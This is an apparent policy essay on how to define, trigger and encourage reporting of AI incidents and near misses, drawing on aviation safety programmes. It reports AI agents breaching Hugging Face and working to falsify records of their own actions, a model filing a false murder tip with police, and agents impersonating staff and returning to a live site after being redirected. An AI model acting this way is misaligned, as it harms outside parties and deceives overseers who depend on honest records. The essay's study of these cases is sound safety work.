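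The other case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, more than two months later. The model had instructions not to log in to accounts, create them, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. But nothing expressly barred it from submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

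In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems for misbehaviour, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory Labs redirected the agents to a copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice. Both organisations published accounts, though no rule required them to.

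The table applies each definition to the four cases, regardless of whether a law was in force at the time or covered the company. Apart from the California ruling on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the wording, and a regulator might disagree with them.

| Case | EU "serious incident" | California and New York "critical safety incident" | Federal "control incident" | Federal "control near-miss" |
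|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable, depending on how serious the harm to property or legal rights was | No, according to California officials | Yes | No, because control failed |
| State Department forms | No, none of the four outcomes | No injury and no known deception of Anthropic | Probably | Only if the applications were not "significant" |
| Philadelphia tip | No, none of the four outcomes | No injury and no known deception of Anthropic | Probably, but the limit was implicit | Only if the tip was not "significant" |
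| Epoch AI website | No, none of the four outcomes | No injury, and the test was meant to provoke misbehaviour | Probably, unless "never give up" counts as an instruction | Only if the probing was not "significant" |

California announced its decision on Hugging Face at a state legislature hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

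This reading is defensible. Nobody was injured, so the case depends on the deception item, whose conditions Arnold and Llerena had examined in July. They thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The exemption for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet because the damage was limited.

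METR's findings, published 16 days after the hearing, bear on the deception condition. Agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would check them. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a scorer marks answers and is not one of the developer's controls. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack is alarming, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it shows a "materially increased" risk of mass death. The classification depends on evidence from an investigation that OpenAI was free to refuse.

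The federal wording is harder to apply to the Philadelphia tip than to the Hugging Face breach, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages, which could be read generously to include filling in the form. The tip probably still exceeded the "implicit" limits, since it is hard to imagine an operator approving a false statement to the police about a murder. The same reasoning applies to the Epoch case, in which an order to keep trying did not authorize impersonation. Without the word "implicit", a company could avoid having control incidents by giving its agents vague instructions.

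### What makes a near miss hard to define for AI

Air traffic controllers can measure how far apart two aircraft were, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI agent came to doing harm. One substitute would be to count the safeguards that remained between the agent and the harm. In these cases, though, the safeguards that worked were mostly outside the developer's organization. The State Department did not process incomplete applications, the Philadelphia tip was lost among spam, and Hugging Face detected the intruders itself. A developer can't know how good other organizations' safeguards are. If the model had made up a name and phone number, for example, the Philadelphia tip might have reached a detective.

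Tests raise a different problem because their designers want to see bad behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a mishap in its own cyberattack tests, says the institute works "under deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access on and some safety filters off, to learn what models can do. If an agent attacks a dummy target in a sealed test, that is a test result and should not be reported as a near miss. Classification gets harder when the test is less sealed than its designers think, or when the agent does something they were not testing for. Both happened in the Hugging Face case, so an exemption for all tests would have excluded the most serious event of the year.

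What counts as one event is also unclear. Willison (2026) quotes AISI as finding 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its challenges. AISI treated these as a single incident, but someone else could count 19. Anthropic's visa applications could likewise count as one incident or 20, and the Hugging Face breach as one or 700.

Large numbers of runs also affect comparisons between companies. If each run has a probability *p* of crossing a boundary, and runs are independent, then the chance of at least one crossing in *n* runs is

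1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that *p* is 0.1%. A developer that does 100 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing a crossing, and one that does 1,000 runs has a 63% chance, even though their models are equally well behaved. If developers had to report crossings but not the number of runs, careful testers would therefore look dangerous. People would also be tempted to dismiss a single crossing in 1,000 runs as a fluke, when customers who gave the same model a million similar tasks could expect about 1,000 crossings.

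The last difficulty is that the harm may depend on abilities that today's models lack. According to the Greek news report, Anthropic acknowledged that the behaviour it had found did little damage but could do far more in stronger models. When an engineer says that a near collision "could have caused harm", she means that the same aircraft could have collided if one had arrived a few seconds earlier or later. With AI, the phrase could refer to the same model with worse luck or to a more capable model behaving the same way.

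Which events count as near misses depends heavily on whether we ask what could have happened with worse luck or with a more capable model. The false tip was a near miss by any standard, because with worse luck it could have sent detectives after an innocent person. An agent that clumsily tries and fails to copy itself to another computer might have had no chance of succeeding, in which case the attempt would count only if we imagine a more capable model. Safety researchers would very much want to hear about it, but a definition that covers everything that would be dangerous in a much better model covers nearly every mistake a model makes. A workable compromise is to use worse luck as the general test and to name a few kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with monitoring, that count even when they had no chance of working.

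### Testing possible triggers

Judgements of potential harm are very unreliable, which is a reason to use a short list of observable triggers instead. The four cases show what several obvious triggers would miss.

One possible criterion is escape from a sealed environment. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that, in the summer's first wave of disclosures, only the Hugging Face agents had broken out. In other cases, an outside testing company had given models internet access by mistake, or AISI had done so on purpose. This criterion would also exclude the Philadelphia tip, since that model's job was to visit live web pages.

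Another possible trigger is unauthorised access to private systems or data. This again covers the Hugging Face case but not the other three, because the forms were open to the public and Epoch lost no private data. Such a trigger excludes failed attempts, which a near-miss system most needs to collect. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe two failed hacking attempts and much other aggressive probing, some of which broke the sites' stated rules. They found no case in which the agents reached non-public information, so none of this activity would have been reportable.

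A third candidate, any crossing of a stated task boundary outside a sealed test, works better than the first two. It covers the Hugging Face case, and it covers the State Department forms because the model's task was to use the practice copy. It probably covers the Epoch case from the moment the agents left the copy for the live site. It also has the advantage of relying on a written rule, since the English hospital study found that staff were readier to report a colleague who had broken a protocol. "Sealed" would have to mean that nothing got out, because OpenAI wrongly believed that its test was sealed.

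This trigger misses the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic never told the model not to submit forms. Under such a trigger, the fewer limits a company writes down, the fewer events it has to report. A rule could prevent this by setting a minimum boundary for every company. For example, it could require companies to report any false statement to an outside person or organisation, and any attempt to get into that party's systems, unless the party had agreed to take part in the test. Neely reports that Epoch has proposed informed consent before testing as a minimum standard for companies that run such tests. Companies that adopted it would have a record of who had agreed, which would make the consent exception easy to check.

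The trigger also leaves out everything that happens inside a sealed test. If the OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and worked on falsifying their records without reaching the internet, the event would have involved no boundary outside the test, but OpenAI would still have learned that its methods for isolating and monitoring agents did not work. So a second trigger should cover interference with monitoring or with the separation between agents, wherever it occurs, except in tests designed to elicit it. Together, the two triggers cover all four cases and require fewer judgements than the terms "significant" or "reasonably foreseeable". They would still miss failures that nobody has thought of, so a developer should also be able to report an event simply because its engineers cannot explain it.

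### GovAI's case for a wider scope, and the risk of flooding

In a September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports at the time, but people learned about some of the recent events from independent researchers and about others from disclosures by developers, government testers and companies that AI agents had broken into. GovAI concludes that the rules have large gaps.

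The argument for covering training, evaluation and internal use is strong, because all four cases happened in training or testing and a rule limited to released products would have missed them. Arnold and Llerena add that developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI now wants a stricter law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

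Near misses are more contentious, but the Hugging Face case shows why they could be worth reporting. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the breach. An early report might have prompted a closer look at the sandbox. However, a *New York Times* story, republished by DT Next as *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, says that researchers did not realise at the time what the agents were doing. If so, a duty to report control near misses would have achieved little, because nobody would have recognised one. A duty to report unexplained activity might have worked, but it would also have produced many false alarms.

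The main objection to GovAI's proposal is that an agency asking for near misses from companies that run millions of agents could receive more reports than it can read. OpenAI's experience gives this objection some weight. In the same story, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the most serious incidents first, before lesser ones such as agents spamming websites, and expected the review to take months because of the number of cases and the need to verify each one. If OpenAI needs months to sort through its own cases, a state emergency-services office is unlikely to do it faster.

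The number of reports the agency would receive depends mainly on what counts as one report. Suppose a hypothetical developer does a million agent runs a month. If one run in 10,000 crosses a boundary and affects an outsider, that makes 100 events. If a safeguard blocks an attempt in one of every 500 runs, that makes another 2,000 near misses. With one report per run, the agency would receive 2,100 reports a month from this developer alone. But if the 100 crossings come from five faults and the 2,000 blocked attempts come from 20 patterns of behaviour, one report per cause would reduce the total to 25.

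Grouping runs by cause saves work for the agency but not for the developer, which still has to examine the 2,100 runs to find the 25 causes. A developer might also put unrelated failures under one heading to keep its total low. Each report should therefore give the number of events and the number of runs they came from, so that the agency can see whether one "cause" accounts for a suspiciously large share of the runs.

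Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to limit the burden. They would ask for brief reports on a wide range of events and require demanding disclosures for only a narrow range. Companies could send less urgent reports periodically and combine similar cases. An agency with the power to adjust the rules could also stop requiring reports on a type of event once it was well understood.

Some near misses may not need a formal report. NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguish formal notification of a government body from a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A blocked attempt that fits a known pattern belongs in such an exchange, and perhaps in a quarterly total. An agent that deceives a stranger, breaks into someone's system or tampers with its own monitoring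 should be reported promptly, even if it did no damage. With that division, GovAI's wider scope would probably add dozens of reports a year per developer rather than thousands, although nobody has tried it yet and the true figure could be quite different.

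## Blame and immunity for the person who reports

With a clear definition, an engineer knows which events to report, but she may still prefer to keep quiet about one she caused. Since the 1960s, United States aviation has tried to change this by limiting when the regulator and employers can punish people who report. Its two main programmes are now the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). ASRS reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anybody. In ASAP, the employer, the union and the regulator decide together how to respond to each report.

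### Reporting to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend the certificates they need to fly. In 1975 it started a reporting programme that promised immunity, but pilots and controllers distrusted it. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that most aviation organisations opposed the programme, partly because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. In 1976 the FAA had NASA take over the reports.

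The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the current procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it to the FAA and to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, with the name still attached.
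3. An analyst reads the report and can contact the reporter with questions. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics for this, along with active and retired pilots.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time of receipt and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA, again without names.

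A report is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports in 1979 needed a call to the reporter before then, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.

One early report came from a pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had told him he could descend to 3,500 feet, and he had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. It was the second report of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

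The FAA may not use these reports, or anything it learns from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It may still hear about a violation from somebody else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. It can then investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
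- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is proof of filing. AIN's *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) explains that the strip protects only the person named on it, so a captain can't file on behalf of the first officer.

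In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot, describes a typical case. Another radio call blocked part of a controller's message telling him to stay out of the restricted airspace around a busy airport, and he thought he had clearance to enter. He flew through a corner of it and filed a report. Nothing came of the mistake, but the same confusion could have ended badly on another day.

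The promise not to impose a penalty only matters if the FAA hears about the event from another source. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a probability *q* of this, and that a suspension would cost her as much as *S* hours of work. By filing a report, she gains

*q* × *S* − time spent on the form

If *q* is 10%, *S* is 200 hours and the form takes half an hour, filing saves her 19.5 hours on average. If nobody else could have noticed the mistake, *q* is zero and the promise gives her no reason to file. She can still report safely, because the FAA can't use what she writes, but her only reason to do so would be to get the problem fixed. The promise therefore mainly attracts reports of mistakes that had witnesses. It would also lose its value if the FAA stopped punishing pilots who don't report.

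### Deciding each case together

NASA can pass on a lesson but can't retrain a pilot or rewrite an airline's checklist. ASAP sends reports to people who can. Its first test covered only one airline's pilots, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, but the program is now open to mechanics, flight attendants and other groups.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes a reporting programme that begins with an agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union. Employees report to a programme manager, normally at the company, who forwards each report to a committee made up of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. The committee decides whether to accept the report into the programme. Since 2018, reports have been presumed to qualify under federal law unless the committee finds a reason to exclude them.

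The committee decides by consensus, which means every member must find a decision acceptable, though not necessarily the best one. If members can't agree on a report about a possible violation, the FAA inspector decides.

The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations and of events outside the person's job. It also excludes reports involving what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The committee may exclude someone who repeats a mistake it has already dealt with. It can consider whether a report was late, unless the report is the FAA's only source of information about the event.

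If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The committee may require corrective steps, such as extra training, and can exclude the report if the employee doesn't complete them. The training should not appear in the employee's personnel file. The company can't use the report to discipline anyone, except in Big Five cases, but it can act on evidence it obtained independently.

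Suppose a first officer reports a mistake that the captain also made. The committee can invite the captain to file a report too, which gives him the same protection. If he doesn't file one, the FAA inspector refers his part in the event for investigation. This gives colleagues a reason to add their own accounts.

ASAP reporters give up some privacy, since their employer may know who they are, in return for a better chance that someone will fix the problem. The company can still reject a recommendation to change its procedures, as long as the programme manager records the reason.

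### Just culture as a decision procedure

Both programmes protect honest mistakes and exclude serious misconduct, and a just culture policy provides a procedure for telling the two apart. David Marx, an American safety consultant who brought the idea into health care, divides behaviour into three kinds in the best-known version of his scheme. Human error is an unintended slip or mistake, and the manager should console the person. At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk, made by someone who doesn't see the risk or thinks it is justified. The manager should coach that person. Reckless behaviour is a conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and may call for punishment.

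Suppose an engineer has to disconnect a test machine from the internet before an AI agent starts work on it. She leaves it connected, and overnight the agent submits a form on a live website. She finds out in the morning. Marx's scheme gives a different answer depending on why she left it connected:

- She forgot because a colleague interrupted her halfway through the checklist. This is human error. The company should reassure her and make it impossible to start the test while the connection is open.
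- She left it connected on purpose because software updates fail without it. Everyone on her team does this, and none of them has considered what an agent might do with the connection. This is at-risk behaviour. Her manager should explain the danger and find another way to deliver updates.
- A colleague had warned her that this agent was likely to interfere with real websites, and she ignored him to save ten minutes. This is reckless, and discipline is reasonable.

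The agent did the same thing in all three cases. The answers would not change if the agent had never used the connection, because under Marx's scheme they depend on the choice and not the result. Ignoring the result is hard because outcomes strongly affect how people judge a decision.

In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the British psychologist James Reason proposed a sequence of questions for deciding whether to blame someone. A manager asks whether the person meant to cause harm, whether they had taken drugs or alcohol, and whether they knowingly broke a rule that was clear and workable. The manager then applies the substitution test by asking whether someone with the same training and experience might have done the same in that situation. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense.

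A manager could describe the interruption to several peers of the engineer who forgot the last step, without telling them what the agent did, and ask whether they could be sure of remembering that step. If they couldn't, punishing her would achieve little. Suppose every engineer forgets this step once in 200 set-ups and the company does 1,000 set-ups a year. About five machines a year will be left connected. Dismissing one engineer won't change that, but it will encourage the others to hide their mistakes.

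The engineer who wanted her updates also passes the substitution test, because her whole team does the same. So a pass means the company should look for a cause beyond the individual, not that the behaviour was safe.

She would do worse under the aviation rules. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, and ASAP excludes anything a person does knowing it is prohibited. If the company had a written rule about disconnecting machines, a policy copied from aviation would deny her protection, even though Marx would coach her. An AI developer should probably protect routine shortcuts like this, at least the first time someone reports one, because safety staff need to know which rules engineers ignore, and those engineers are best placed to tell them.

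### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, criticizes just culture schemes for concentrating on where to draw the line between honest mistakes and misconduct instead of on who gets to draw it. In his book *Just Culture*, he argues that recklessness is a judgment that someone with authority makes about an act, usually after learning how it ended, rather than a property of the act that an investigator can simply discover.

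In the invented case, the engineer's manager may have set the deadline that made ten minutes seem worth saving. If he also decides whether she was reckless, he has an interest in finding that she was. She can foresee this when deciding whether to report.

Someone has to decide, and a published procedure constrains managers more than having none, but words such as "substantial" and "unjustifiable" still leave them a lot of discretion. ASAP answers the objection better by giving employees a representative on the committee and making consensus the normal rule. It still answers it only partly, because the FAA inspector decides when consensus fails.

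Dekker doesn't propose a system that excuses everybody, so a second reply, that the public won't accept one, doesn't apply to his approach. He favours a restorative approach, which involves establishing who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. This could work well when the engineer is willing to help repair the damage. It offers less protection against someone who keeps taking the same risk, so a company would still need some way to remove that person from the work.

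Dekker's objection shows that organizations should choose the judges as carefully as they write the definitions, but not that they should abandon the line. This matters especially at AI companies, where engineers usually have no union to appoint a representative. A company could let staff elect one and exclude anyone who managed the work from the panel.

### What happened when regulators offered immunity

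In 1968 the FAA began studying how often aircraft nearly collided. Under an earlier voluntary scheme, it could still discipline a pilot who had reported an event if it had other evidence of that event. For the new project, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) promised immunity to pilots, controllers and anyone else involved in a reported near collision. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), also from the FAA, explained that many people had kept quiet for fear of enforcement, and extended the immunity to the end of 1971. The FAA then let the immunity lapse because later reports had only confirmed the 1968 findings, according to an official chronology reprinted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

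Eisenbraun cites congressional testimony that, after the immunity ended, reports fell so sharply that they were no longer useful. This is weak evidence that immunity works, though people often cite it. Eisenbraun gives no counts, and he says the immunity ended about a year after the programme began, when it lasted four years. The witness also represented aviation groups that were fighting to keep a later immunity.

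Even with counts, it would be hard to draw a conclusion, because the FAA's records of near collisions were poor. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how the agency cited falling numbers in the early 1980s as evidence that flying was still safe after it had dismissed most of its air traffic controllers. A consumer group then found that many reports had never reached the database. The FAA raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. A drop in recorded near collisions after 1971 could likewise have come from changes in record-keeping.

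The chronology also contains evidence that immunity didn't bring in a representative set of reports. Most of the dangerous near collisions reported in 1968 happened in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. Accident investigators found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncrowded airspace at or near airports without air traffic control. Pilots at small airfields may have been less likely to notice another aircraft or to know about the programme, and immunity can't help with either problem.

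The change of recipient from the FAA to NASA in 1976 is a more informative comparison. The FAA's 1975 programme had already promised immunity to people who reported, with exceptions such as recklessness and accidents. According to testimony cited by Eisenbraun, reports increased about tenfold once NASA took over. This suggests that the recipient matters a great deal, but at about the same time the waiver began to cover everyone involved in a reported event, and aviation organisations started to recommend the system to their members.

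Denmark made a larger change in 2001, when a new law required air traffic controllers to report certain safety events, protected them from punishment for what they reported, and kept the reports from the public. Controllers who failed to report could face a penalty. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, said it received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The European Union later adopted similar rules in Regulation 376/2014.

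The number of dangerous events can't have risen 65-fold in a year, so nearly all of this increase must come from people reporting more. Much of it was in kinds of event that nobody had reported before. Losses of separation offer the best comparison because they have a fixed definition, and reports of them rose roughly threefold, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Denmark introduced the duty and the immunity together, so we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone.

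Amy Edmondson's 1996 hospital study looked at leadership rather than immunity. She expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. In eight units at two hospitals, she compared staff surveys with errors found through nurses' reports and reviews of patient records. Detected error rates varied about tenfold across the units, and units with better-rated leaders had higher rates. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, interviewed staff and found that those in the high-rate units were more open about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that good leaders probably made staff more willing to reveal errors.

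This interpretation is plausible, but the study covered only eight units, and with a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nobody assigned leaders to units at random either, so the well-led units may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. The study is better evidence that a high error count can be a good sign than that a particular policy will produce such a count.

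American railways adopted NASA's approach in the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). According to NASA, the Federal Railroad Administration and the FAA chose NASA as an intermediary because the public trusts it. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a similar system for veterans' hospitals, where federal law also protected the reports from legal discovery.

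The evaluations of C3RS are useful because they measured safety as well as the number of reports. The railroad regulator reported that, at one early site, trains moved about 30% more cars between incidents after the programme began and managers brought fewer disciplinary cases. But railways volunteered for the programme, and those that joined may already have been improving. A site that joined after a bad year would probably have improved anyway. The fall in disciplinary cases is also partly automatic, since managers had agreed not to punish people for events they reported.

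These cases make it likely that people report more when they feel safe from punishment. The Danish increase is so large that only a change in reporting can explain it, and it fits with what happened when NASA took over from the FAA. But no case separates the effect of immunity from the effects of changes in who receives the reports, the rules or union support, so nobody can say how many extra reports a company would get by promising immunity alone.

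### The moral-hazard objection

Immunity could also make people less careful, because they know a report will save them from punishment. Economists call this moral hazard. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, made this argument in 1979 when he tried to remove the waiver from NASA's system. He said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

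According to Bond's figures, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver blocked another 116, or 26% of the 440 cases. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the figures. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. If both percentages refer to the same 116 cases, about 37 remain, or 8% of the 440.

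These figures measure how much enforcement the FAA lost, but not whether pilots became more careless. Bond had no direct evidence that they did. His opponents pointed out that none of the abuses had led to an accident, which isn't very convincing because the waiver never covered accidents. Their better argument was that only about 3% of reports involved enforcement at all.

After a hearing in Congress, the FAA compromised by narrowing the waiver. The table compares the protection under four sets of rules.

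| | Near-collision programme, 1968–71 | ASRS, 1976–79 | ASRS since 1979 | ASAP now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | FAA | NASA | NASA | Committee of company, employees and FAA |
| Who is protected | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Only the person who files | Only people who file |
| Protection | No FAA action | No FAA discipline | No fine or suspension, but the FAA can record a violation | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report |
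| Main exclusions | None | Crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a recent earlier violation | Recklessness, intent, the Big Five |

Each limit addresses part of the objection. The waiver excludes deliberate acts, so a pilot can't plan a violation and use a report as cover. The five-year condition stops someone from relying on the waiver repeatedly, because the FAA records the first violation. The ten-day limit makes it harder to wait and see whether anyone else has noticed.

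Defenders of the old waiver feared that these limits would reduce reporting. Pilots and controllers were sending about 5,500 reports a year at the time. By May 2017, NASA had received over 1.3 million reports since 1976, an average of more than 30,000 a year (NASA, 2017). So the narrower promise didn't destroy the system, but it may not have caused the growth either, because air traffic increased and NASA made filing easier. The new rule also required two pilots who made one mistake together to file separately, which raises the number of reports without adding any events.

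Moral hazard is probably a greater danger at an AI company than in a cockpit. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful because they will be on board if the aircraft crashes. An engineer who leaves a test machine connected is unlikely to suffer any of the harm, so more of her motivation to be careful comes from the threat of discipline. This is a reason to copy aviation's exclusions, but it doesn't justify punishing honest mistakes, because threats do little to prevent unintended acts.

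### Blame inside an AI company

A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is reporting her own mistake. When an AI agent misbehaves, it is less obvious whose error the report describes. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, could be the model's error or that of whoever wrote instructions that didn't bar it from submitting forms. Anyone who trained the model or ignored an earlier warning may also have contributed.

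This makes it tempting to blame the model. Staff may find it easier to report that an agent did something strange than that a colleague left a connection open, which could increase the number of reports. But a report that mentions only the agent leaves out the mistake the company can fix most easily, and if a report mentions only the misconfigured machine, managers may treat the event as closed and never ask why the agent looked for a way out. A report should therefore describe both what the agent did and which human decisions made it possible, without naming the people who made them.

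AI staff also face different risks from aviation staff. AI engineers don't need a licence, so regulators have no licence penalty to waive. The main threat comes from their employer. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, and an engineer who loses her job may also lose shares she hasn't yet fully earned. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose even shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Milder consequences, such as a poor performance review or removal from an important project, may be more common and are much harder to prove.

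A copy of NASA's system would therefore protect an AI engineer's identity but would not bind the employer who might punish her. ASAP is a closer model because the company gives up the right to use the report for discipline. A developer could adopt ASAP's rule about personnel files and keep safety reports out of performance reviews and bonus decisions.

AI agents usually leave detailed logs, which makes a promise of immunity for reporting more valuable. An engineer who keeps quiet about a connected machine runs a real risk that a colleague will find out. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of this, and discipline would be as bad for her as losing 200 hours, a reliable promise of immunity is worth 60 hours to her. But the promise is worth almost nothing if nobody reads the logs, or if managers never discipline people for concealing mistakes.

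Whistleblower laws do little for this engineer, because they mainly protect people who report wrongdoing or danger. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against covered employees who report that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only sets up test machines may not qualify. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

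Suppose our engineer tells her manager that she left the machine connected and an agent submitted a form. Nobody was at risk of dying in a catastrophe, and the company may not have broken any law, so her report probably falls outside SB 53. Even if the law covered her report, it would only forbid the company from punishing her for reporting. The company could still try to discipline her for leaving the machine connected. She would have to argue that this was a pretext, whereas a pilot only has to produce a stamped strip.

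Company policies mostly have the same gap. OpenAI published a policy in 2024 that forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and gives them a hotline they can use anonymously. Anthropic promised its staff a way to report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. These policies help someone who thinks management is ignoring a danger. To encourage people to report their own mistakes, a company would also have to promise not to punish the mistake itself, set exclusions and a time limit, and name the people who decide whether the promise applies.

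### Why the company remains exposed

A company's promise to its engineer doesn't bind the regulator, and aviation has a separate scheme for violations by companies. If an ASAP report reveals that an airline has broken a rule, the FAA can deal with the airline under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, in which it refrains from penalties if the company discloses the violation and promptly corrects it. The airline can still disclose the violation after the FAA has learned about it from an employee's report.

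As a side effect, this arrangement gives an airline a reason to blame the individual employee. The FAA may accept the committee's remedy for the employee, such as retraining, as all or part of the airline's own remedy, but only if it finds that the violation was entirely the employee's doing and not the result of a weakness in the company's procedures. Immunity makes this explanation easier for the employee to accept, since she won't be punished, but a faulty procedure may remain in use. An AI developer under similar rules would have the same reason to report that an engineer forgot a step and leave out the deadline pressure that contributed to the mistake.

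Politicians may also be reluctant to extend immunity from individuals to companies. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argues that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI providers the deal that pilots get, especially after the disclosures of 2026. He adds that controllers can see aircraft on radar, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to reveal. This is a serious difficulty, because immunity is only worth having if the authorities might find out some other way. A company has much less reason to worry that a regulator will see its logs than an engineer has to worry that her employer will.

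The two kinds of protection can conflict. If a company promises immunity and its engineers respond by writing 200 frank reports instead of 20, management learns more about the company's risks, but the company also has 180 more documents that a regulator might demand. A safety team will usually accept that tradeoff, but the company's lawyers may not. They can weaken the promise without withdrawing it, for example by telling engineers to speak to them before writing anything down.

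## Quotas, bonuses and rewards for reporting

A promise of immunity makes reporting less risky for an engineer but gives her no positive reason to do it. Some employers supply a reason by setting report quotas, paying for each report or recognising useful ones. Many also pay bonuses for low accident rates to reward care, but staff can earn them just as well by not reporting accidents.

The table shows how a purely self-interested person would respond to each incentive. Real people also report because they want faults fixed, so the effects should be weaker.

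| Incentive | What earns the reward | Self-interested response | Number of reports | Quality of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report quota | Filing a minimum number in a period | File the quickest and safest reports, then stop | Rises to the quota | Falls |
| Payment per report | Each report that someone accepts | File whenever the expected payment is worth more than the time | Rises without a limit | Depends on what a report costs to write |
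| Accident-free bonus | A period with few or no recorded accidents | Hide whatever is easy to hide | Falls, especially for minor events | Early warnings disappear |
| Recognition | A report that teaches something | Report instructive events and describe them well | Rises slightly | Rises if staff trust the judges |

### Report quotas

An engineer who has to file two reports a month will mostly look for the events that are easiest to report. A loose cable takes five minutes to describe and embarrasses nobody, so she would rather report that than admit she left a test machine connected to the internet. If she sees three events in March and expects few in April, she also has a reason to hold one back for April's quota.

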